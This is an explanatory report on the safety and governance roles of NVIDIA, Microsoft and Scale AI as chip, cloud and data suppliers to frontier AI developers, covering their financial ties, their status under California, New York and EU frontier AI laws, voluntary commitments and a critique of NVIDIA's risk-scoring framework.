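# NVIDIA, Microsoft and Scale AI as suppliers to frontier AI: their safety and governance roles compared with those of model developers

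## What chip, cloud and data suppliers do for a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time, though laws and companies set the threshold differently. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are model developers, organisations that train a model and decide whether to release it. Public debate about severe risks from AI mostly focuses on developers, and the leading ones publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

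Model developers buy or rent much of what they need, such as chips, cloud computing, training data and tests, from firms called upstream actors. NVIDIA designs AI chips, Microsoft rents out computing through its cloud business, Azure, and Scale AI sells training data and tests. NVIDIA and Microsoft also train their own models, so each is both a supplier and a developer. A safety practice that either company follows in one role does not necessarily extend to the other.

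### From the chip to the release

To train a new model, a developer such as OpenAI first needs chips. Training takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and AI accelerators (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) do many of these at once. NVIDIA designs accelerators and the systems around them. It also decides which buyers to serve and, when chips run short, in what order. When NVIDIA (2025) announced its results for the autumn of 2025, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that cloud GPUs were "sold out".

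The company that buys NVIDIA's chips is often not the one that trains the model. In the three months to 25 October 2026, hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centres, bought $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent because a data centre for advanced models holds tens of thousands of accelerators and has a high up-front cost. The developer decides how much computing to contract for and with whom, and the cloud provider builds, powers and guards the site. Companies now state the size of the largest deals in electric power. In 2025, NVIDIA announced at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for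 OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic.

Then comes pre-training, the first large run, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. The usual measure of its scale is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters (the values that the model adjusts as it learns) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it reads. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 20,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run lasts 4.5 million seconds, about 52 days.

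The developer decides nearly everything important during those 52 days, including the model's design, the training text and when to stop. The cloud provider keeps the machines running. But anyone who knows how many chips a customer used, how fast they ran and for how long can estimate the training FLOP without seeing the model.

After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Data labelling, in which people write, rank or correct examples for the model to learn from, partly fixes this. Labelling began with simpler material. According to Exame's *Como Alexandr Wang se tornou bilionário e peça-chave para ascensão da Meta* (2026), Scale AI specialised in labelling and organising data so that machines could tell a tree from a flower or a car from a pedestrian. For a language model, a worker might write a good answer to a question, choose the better of two answers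 or correct a piece of code. The developer orders the data and sets the instructions, while the supplier finds the workers and checks their work.

Those examples go into post-training, the training after the first large run, which shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. A labeller's judgement influences the model at this stage, but only through instructions the developer approved and examples it chose to keep. The developer then tests the model. Its safety framework may set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards. It may also bring in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test the model. They can report a bad result, but the developer ordinarily decides what to do about it.

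The developer also decides whether to release a model, but it still depends on suppliers to do so, because a model needs accelerators to answer users as well as to train. Until April 2026, Microsoft's cloud was the only one through which other companies' software could use OpenAI's models. A new agreement that month let OpenAI sell on any cloud, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. A developer can also publish an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone may download and run. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model, and no single cloud provider can switch off every copy.

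### To see, to refuse, to change

A supplier may hold three different powers over what its customers build, and a firm can be strong in one and weak in another.

A supplier may be able to see what a customer does, and cloud providers are well placed to do so. Heim and colleagues point out that these providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The researchers judge that a provider could probably use this information to tell a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model, and to add up the computing that the run consumed. An important limit for safety is that, without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently confirm what the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. NVIDIA ordinarily sees less than that once its chips are in someone else's building. Scale AI has a narrower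 but more revealing view, since the tasks a developer orders presumably show which abilities it is trying to build.

A supplier may be able to refuse or stop supply. A cloud provider can do so during a training run or after release. NVIDIA can decline a sale, but the chips it has already delivered will normally keep working. Scale AI can decline to supply more data, but it cannot remove earlier data from a trained model. The effect of a refusal depends on what else the customer can buy. HotHardware lists OpenAI agreements with Amazon's cloud ($38 billion), Oracle (a reported $300 billion), Google and the smaller provider CoreWeave, so Microsoft alone could no longer stop OpenAI's work. NVIDIA also has rivals. Its 2025 announcement described Anthropic as about to run on NVIDIA infrastructure "for the first time", which implies that Anthropic had become a leading developer mainly by using other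 companies' chips.

A supplier may also be able to alter what it supplies in ways that change the resulting model or its use, though it cannot rewrite a developer's model at will. Scale AI does this routinely, because the quality and slant of the training examples it supplies affect a model's behaviour. A chip designer could build in functions that limit where or how a chip runs, and a cloud provider could put filters around the models it hosts.

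Heim and colleagues want governments to turn some of this into duties. Compute providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. These duties would complement the regulation of developers. The proposal covers what providers could do and is not evidence of what they actually do. It is also harder to apply when the cloud provider and the developer are one company, because no outside supplier can see how much computing the developer uses or refuse to provide it. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company must not escape the rules by calling its computing internal.

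### The three companies at the end of 2026

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year before, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026) fairly calls it the world's dominant AI chipmaker, but its share of all AI chips cannot be calculated from its revenue alone, because customers such as Google also design their own. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after the disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is interim chief executive.

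NVIDIA also develops the Nemotron family of open models. On 1 December 2026 it announced a fourth generation, starting with Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, and promised "frontier accuracy" on coding and office tasks, a claim that others can't check until the model is released. Developing Nemotron requires NVIDIA to make decisions that selling chips does not: what to train on, what the model should refuse, and whether to publish the parameters.

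In October 2026, Microsoft reported Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time, at $33.2 billion for the quarter to 30 September, up 48% in a year, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Google Cloud reported $30.7 billion the same day, including subscriptions to Google's office software. Microsoft is therefore among the largest cloud providers, but its market share can't be calculated from these figures, which exclude Amazon, the other big seller.

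Microsoft also develops its own models, though its current effort is recent. At its Build conference in 2026, it presented seven models under the name MAI. The most ambitious, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Microsoft says it trained the model from scratch on commercially licensed data, without material from OpenAI's or anyone else's models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company was now "fully participating at the frontier", but HotHardware left open whether MAI-Thinking-1 could match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in real work.

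Scale AI is much smaller and, as a private company, does not publish quarterly accounts. Scale AI (2026) says it has two businesses, one supplying data for frontier models and the other supplying companies and governments with applications that run on such models. It says its data business "underpins model development at many of the major frontier labs", without naming any. 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists Meta, the accountants EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense among Scale AI's customers and gives its latest confirmed valuation as $29 billion. Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, has run the company since August 2026. Scale AI does not compete with its customers at the frontier, as NVIDIA and Microsoft may, although Exame reports that Scale AI's data has gone into versions of Meta's Llama models for national-security uses.

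### Who has paid whom

Money flows both ways between these firms and the developers, and headlines have often given the amount promised rather than the amount paid.

The oldest large tie is Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested around $13.8 billion since 2019 when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and it emerged with a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion (see also Jacobs, *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI*). The stake fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. Microsoft has not explained the fall, but one likely cause is that OpenAI issued new shares that Microsoft did not buy, including those in its $110 billion round of February 2026 (Windows Central, *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*).

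Far more money now flows from OpenAI to Microsoft than the other way. Infobae, citing TechCrunch's reading of a Microsoft filing, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That includes cloud fees and a share of OpenAI's own revenue, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. In October 2025, OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services over several years.

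In September 2025 NVIDIA said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI over time. The two companies never finalised that plan, and NVIDIA instead put about $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 round, as Jacobs reported in *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*. Huang said soon afterwards that he expected no further investments in OpenAI or Anthropic, because both were about to list their shares.

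*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) described talks about NVIDIA guaranteeing the debt for OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio. The proposed guarantee was first $250 billion and then, after investors objected, less than $120 billion. By November, Kress was reporting $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio project called PORTS-Pike, very probably the same site, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). NVIDIA has not paid out that money and would have to do so only if the borrower failed to pay.

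In November 2025, NVIDIA committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft's figure was $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed in return to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Observer reports that part of NVIDIA's money went into Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA has invested the rest or when it will. IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026) treats Microsoft's $5 billion as invested. Microsoft certainly holds a stake, because it booked a paper gain of $3.2 billion on it in the spring quarter of 2026. The German investor article *Microsoft Aktie* reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filings, the company has now committed to pay for at least $44.9 billion of Microsoft cloud services between November 2026 and June 2033, whether or not it uses them. The filings also list Microsoft as both an investor and a competitor.

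These ties most directly affect a supplier's power to refuse a developer. A supplier that cuts off a developer in which it holds shares loses a customer and damages its own investment. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, called NVIDIA "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to a refusal on safety grounds. Huang answered the charge that NVIDIA finances its own demand by saying that its contributions are a small fraction of the capital developers need. That may be true across the industry, but it does little to reduce what NVIDIA would lose. It is less clear that the money buys influence over developers. Two months after NVIDIA's commitment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly compared selling advanced US chips to Chinese customers to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

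Meta, itself a model developer, paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Meta also employs Scale AI's co-founder and former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, and Wang still chairs Scale AI's board. This overlap matters to every rival developer deciding whether to order data from Scale AI.

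## Who counts as a frontier developer in laws and voluntary commitments

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union place their main duties on the organisation that trains a model or puts it on the market. NVIDIA and Microsoft can therefore come under these laws for the models they build, while selling chips or cloud computing brings almost no duties. Scale AI probably falls outside the frontier rules. Under each law, whether a model counts as frontier depends mainly on how much computing went into it, a figure companies often keep private.

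### The legal tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It covers foundation models, which have broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

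A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing. A company can therefore qualify on the first day of training. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

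Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is what NVIDIA takes in every minute or so at its latest quarterly rate.

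Before passing the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definition. Cloud providers' billing records are one obvious way to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

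New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI gives the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and says the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The revenue threshold is also $500 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

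Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a required share. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty as $1,000 for each day without a filing. The state will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. If Microsoft or NVIDIA appears on it, the public will learn that the company considers itself above both thresholds. A company missing from the list might be below a threshold or might have failed to file.

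The EU AI Act has lower compute thresholds and no revenue test. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rough guide, Commission guidelines from July 2025 add a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

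The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

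### NVIDIA, Microsoft and Scale AI against the thresholds

NVIDIA and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, so each company's status in California and New York depends on whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

For NVIDIA's largest released model, the answer is very probably no. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) gives Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, 550 billion parameters. But Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. When NVIDIA announced the family in December 2025, it said that Ultra would use up to 50 billion at a time. With that figure in the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, the number of tokens needed to reach California's threshold is

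D = 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴

or about 330 trillion, some ten times as many as developers have reported for large recent runs. The rule leaves out post-training, which can consume a lot of computing in a reasoning model, so the result is not quite certain.

In the EU, NVIDIA is almost certainly a provider of general-purpose models. By the same calculation, Nemotron 3 Ultra would reach 10²³ FLOP after only 330 billion tokens, far fewer than any current large model is trained on. It is unclear whether the model counts as posing systemic risk, because it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 33 trillion tokens, and a modern training run can plausibly be that long. The EU Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Nemotron 4 could change NVIDIA's position in all three places, and under California's definition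 it could do so before release.

Microsoft's status in California and New York depends on the compute used for MAI-Thinking-1 and for whatever it is training now. It does not appear to have disclosed either figure. The 52-day example run in the previous section would pass 10²⁶ FLOP if it lasted 58 days. Microsoft has the hardware for a run of that size, but that is not evidence that it has carried one out. Its status as an EU provider of general-purpose models is much clearer. Even Phi-4, a small model released in 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Whether Microsoft also has a model above 10²⁵ FLOP depends on figures it has not made public.

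OpenAI's models do not make Microsoft a frontier developer. SB 53 does not define "train", but in ordinary language OpenAI trains its models and Microsoft supplies machines for the training. Microsoft's 24% stake would matter only for adding up revenue, if it matters at all.

Scale AI has announced no model of its own near these thresholds, and its work on Meta's Llama models does not bring it close to them. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its most compute-intensive open release. Scale AI would have to add more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a version of that model to cross California's threshold, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become the provider of the modified version under the EU guidelines. Nobody has reported fine-tuning by Scale AI that used close to either amount.

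Scale AI's status would be less clear if it lightly adapted an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes the original training run, so the adapted model would be a frontier model. But the law also requires a frontier developer to have used that much computing power itself, which seems to exclude a company that adds only a little to another developer's training. Meta's revenue would probably not count towards Scale AI's, since a non-voting 49% stake does not look like control.

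### What a supplier owes

SB 53 puts no duties on companies for supplying a frontier developer. When OpenAI trains a frontier model on Azure, OpenAI must publish a frontier AI framework and report critical safety incidents. Microsoft, which hosts the training run, does not have to check that the framework exists, keep records of the run or report what it notices. The law also places no duties on NVIDIA for supplying the chips or on Scale AI for supplying training data.

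Developers may still pass some of their duties on to suppliers by contract. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned parameters) from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. If the developer stores the weights on rented machines, it will presumably want security terms in its cloud contract. The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These could include a testing company such as Scale AI, though the developer would remain answerable to the state.

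SB 53's whistleblower rules also apply only to frontier developers. They forbid a developer to retaliate against an employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents and warns the authorities of a catastrophic danger. A Scale AI employee who saw something alarming in a customer's order would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection. That employee, like any member of the public, could still send an incident report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

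SB 53 is ambiguous about Microsoft's obligations because Microsoft both develops its own models and offers OpenAI's. The law defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, without specifying whose model. If an MAI model made Microsoft a frontier developer, a literal reading might require it to publish a transparency report for every new OpenAI model it offers on Azure. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the report must include such things as the model's intended uses and the developer's website, which fits a report by the company that made the model.

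Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers suppliers to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of such a system will need a written agreement with any third party that supplies it with AI systems, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Act's preamble mentions suppliers involved in training, testing and evaluation, so Scale AI's data work for a hiring system could fall within the article. Article 25 does not cover the supply chain of general-purpose models, so it would not apply to the same work for one of those models.

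Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it documentation of the model's abilities and limits. Microsoft receives such information when it builds an OpenAI model into its office software, and NVIDIA may owe it to companies that build products on Nemotron. The provider must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including the computing used and where the training data came from. A developer may need facts from its cloud provider or data supplier to complete this documentation, but it has to obtain them through its contracts.

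Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to secure the model and its "physical infrastructure". If the model ran on Azure, Microsoft would do much of that work, but the developer would be legally responsible for it. The rules that apply directly to supply are export controls on chips and proposed requirements for cloud providers to check their customers, which are separate from these frontier AI laws.

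### Who signed what

A company can sign a voluntary commitment without meeting any legal threshold, such as one based on compute. NVIDIA and Microsoft have each signed three of the five commitments below, and Scale AI has signed one.

| Commitment | NVIDIA | Microsoft | Scale AI | Models covered | Any clause on supplying others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Signed | No | Generative models more powerful than any then on the market | No |
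| White House commitments, September 2023 | Signed | No, had signed in July | Signed | The signatory's own generative models | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Signed February 2025 | Signed May 2024 | No | The signatory's frontier models and systems | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Not on the August 2025 list | Signed | Not on the August 2025 list | General-purpose models; the safety chapter covers only those with systemic risk | Only on information for companies that build on the model |
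| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | No | No | Frontier models that the signatory trains and deploys | Not in its four layers of controls |

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names NVIDIA and Scale AI among them. Many of their promises were similar to the July ones, but these had limited relevance to Scale AI because its customers would ordinarily release the models that its data helped to train.

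In May 2024 the UK government announced the Seoul commitments with 16 companies. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that NVIDIA had joined, along with Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. The update record in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that the government added companies that day.

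The Seoul promise applies to NVIDIA's own models. Suppose a developer using NVIDIA's chips finds that its new model has passed a capability threshold and no available safeguard is good enough. A developer that has signed has promised to stop, but NVIDIA has not promised to withhold the next delivery of chips, even if it knows about the result. Similarly, Microsoft's signature covers the release of an MAI model but does not commit Azure to end a customer's training run.

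The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Microsoft was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, but NVIDIA and Scale AI were not. NVIDIA must still follow the Act wherever it applies, and can show compliance by other means. In the code's transparency chapter, signatories commit to giving information to companies that build on their models, but the chapter has no equivalent for companies that sell chips, computing or data to a developer.

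### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang, who then ran NVIDIA, helped gather support among the guests at the lunch where they agreed to the accord. Satya Nadella attended for Microsoft, which did not sign.

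The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the document is not legally binding, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

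The original text had no timetable either, but the signatories added dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committees by the same date. NVIDIA took part. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Microsoft has not signed the accord, but it helped found the group in 2023 and so may have a say in the standards.

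Microsoft has made other promises as a model developer. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement under which these companies give the government early versions of their models to test before public release. Signing the accord would have added audits of Microsoft's MAI models, but no new duty to examine the models Azure's customers train.

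The accord covers a small part of NVIDIA, which earns nearly all its revenue from data centres. The longest published quotation from the accord is in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Its broad opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, could be read to include chips, but the specific controls begin with "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", and the monitoring concerns a company's own models. An auditor whom NVIDIA hires on these terms would examine its controls on Nemotron, if Nemotron counts as a frontier model, and would have no reason to ask who buys NVIDIA's chips or what they train on them.

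## What the risk frameworks of NVIDIA and Microsoft require

NVIDIA's safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company rates its models, who has to approve them and how engineers score particular dangers. It took effect in August 2025. Microsoft published its own framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later.

Both frameworks treat the companies as model developers. They cover models that NVIDIA and Microsoft build, but contain no rules for a dangerous model that a customer trains on NVIDIA's chips or in Microsoft's cloud. They set out each company's own commitments but don't show whether it has kept them.

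### NVIDIA's five risk levels

NVIDIA first assesses a product during the design stage. It gives the model separate ratings from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest rating becomes the model-risk (MR) level, which determines who must approve the model.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, machine translation | Answers requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
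| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the business unit leader |
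| MR5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

An agent is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal, and a deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same situation. A translation model for hospitals is MR3 because healthcare is MR3, even though translation alone is MR1. If NVIDIA moved a model from transport to defence, its level would rise from MR3 to MR4, and a business unit leader would have to approve the new version before release.

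NVIDIA places frontier models at MR5, the only level at which the decision is made outside the business unit. Simkin and colleagues give the company's AI ethics committee as an example of the "independent committee", but do not say who sits on it or what makes it independent.

Ordinary safeguards do not lower a model's level. The perception software in a self-driving car stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly. But NVIDIA can bring an MR5 model down to MR4 by testing it under defined conditions and then technically confining it to those conditions. The decision then passes from the committee to the business unit leader, who is presumably also responsible for sales. The confinement lasts only while NVIDIA controls the model. Nemotron models have open weights, so anyone who downloads one can run it under other conditions.

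### Scoring one hazard

In the detailed assessment, engineers describe the product, list what could go wrong and score each hazard. For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues name four: help with cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination on a large scale. The formula is

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

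Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2:

| Term | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

The names of the last two terms are confusing because a higher number means the hazard is harder to detect or predict. Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

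Suppose a user gets a model to write code that exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software. An engineer might rate the frequency as medium (3), the harm as intermittent (1) and instantaneous (2), and the misuse as hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score is

3 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 27

The engineer then works out how each safeguard changes the terms. A filter on suspicious requests might cut the frequency to low (2), a cap on requests might slow the onset to rapid (1), and logging might make misuse easy to detect (0.5). The remaining risk is

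2 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 10

These ratings are illustrative, and another engineer could defend different ones. The filter, the cap and the log all operate between the model and its users, so someone running a downloaded copy can remove them, which returns the score for that person's use to 27. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a downloadable model. For Nemotron, the score before safeguards is therefore at least as important as the score after them.

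NVIDIA's example contains a score that its formula can't produce. The template for recording hazards gives disinformation an initial score of 49, but no score between 48 and 64 is possible. The formula multiplies the frequency by two brackets, each of which can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The score is 64 if the frequency and both brackets equal 4. Otherwise, at least one of them is 3 or less, so the score can't exceed 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

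The template then applies three safeguards and arrives at 5. A score of 48 could fall that far only if blocking toxic prompts cut the frequency from high to very low, which is a very optimistic assumption. At any higher frequency, the three safeguards could lower the score to 7.5 at best. Nobody seems to have checked the example against the formula, though its figures may be placeholders, and Simkin and colleagues care more about how risks rank across models than about exact scores.

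A more serious weakness is that the formula ignores how many people a hazard would harm. It calculates severity only as duration plus speed of onset. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill millions. Frequent disinformation that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform also scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. Engineers who ranked hazards by this score alone could give a possible pandemic no more attention than disinformation.

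Other parts of NVIDIA's process may compensate. The company promises to stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA also promises to limit initial access to its weights to essential staff. Separate risk teams have authority to intervene in development and launch decisions, and NVIDIA can pause development "when necessary". But the framework sets no score above which NVIDIA must hold a model back, and no capability threshold for any of the four hazards.

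### Does NVIDIA build frontier models?

Simkin and colleagues state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". On a literal reading, a new model that equals the best from OpenAI or Anthropic is not a frontier model. A model that surpassed them would also stop being a frontier model on release, because it would then be one of the models in existence.

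Elsewhere NVIDIA uses "frontier" in its ordinary sense. Its *What Are Frontier Models?* defines frontier models as "today's most advanced general-purpose AI models" and recommends combining them with open models such as Nemotron, thus treating Nemotron as separate from frontier models.

The test results for Nemotron 3 Ultra fit that placement. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls the model the company's most capable to date and claims accuracy on a par with other open models. In the model card, the information sheet published with the download, NVIDIA (2026) calls Ultra "frontier-scale" but reports mixed results. Ultra scored 56.4 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 67.2 for the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6. It beat all six open rivals at avoiding made-up answers, scoring 78.8 against 74.4 for the next best. NVIDIA ran these tests itself and left out the closed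 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ultra trails open rivals on several tests, so it does not exceed the most advanced models, and the statement in the framework still holds for it.

Nemotron 4 is harder to reconcile with the framework. NVIDIA described the new generation as "open, frontier multimodal models" in its announcement of 1 December 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) had earlier cited a report by The Information that the company meant to challenge the top open-source models globally. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the family will be based on a model that the company developed with the French firm Mistral AI.

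By its own description, NVIDIA is now developing frontier models, and the statement in its safety framework is out of date. Under the framework's definition, however, the statement could remain true for years, because even stronger NVIDIA models would not count as frontier models until one of them outperformed every other model in the world.

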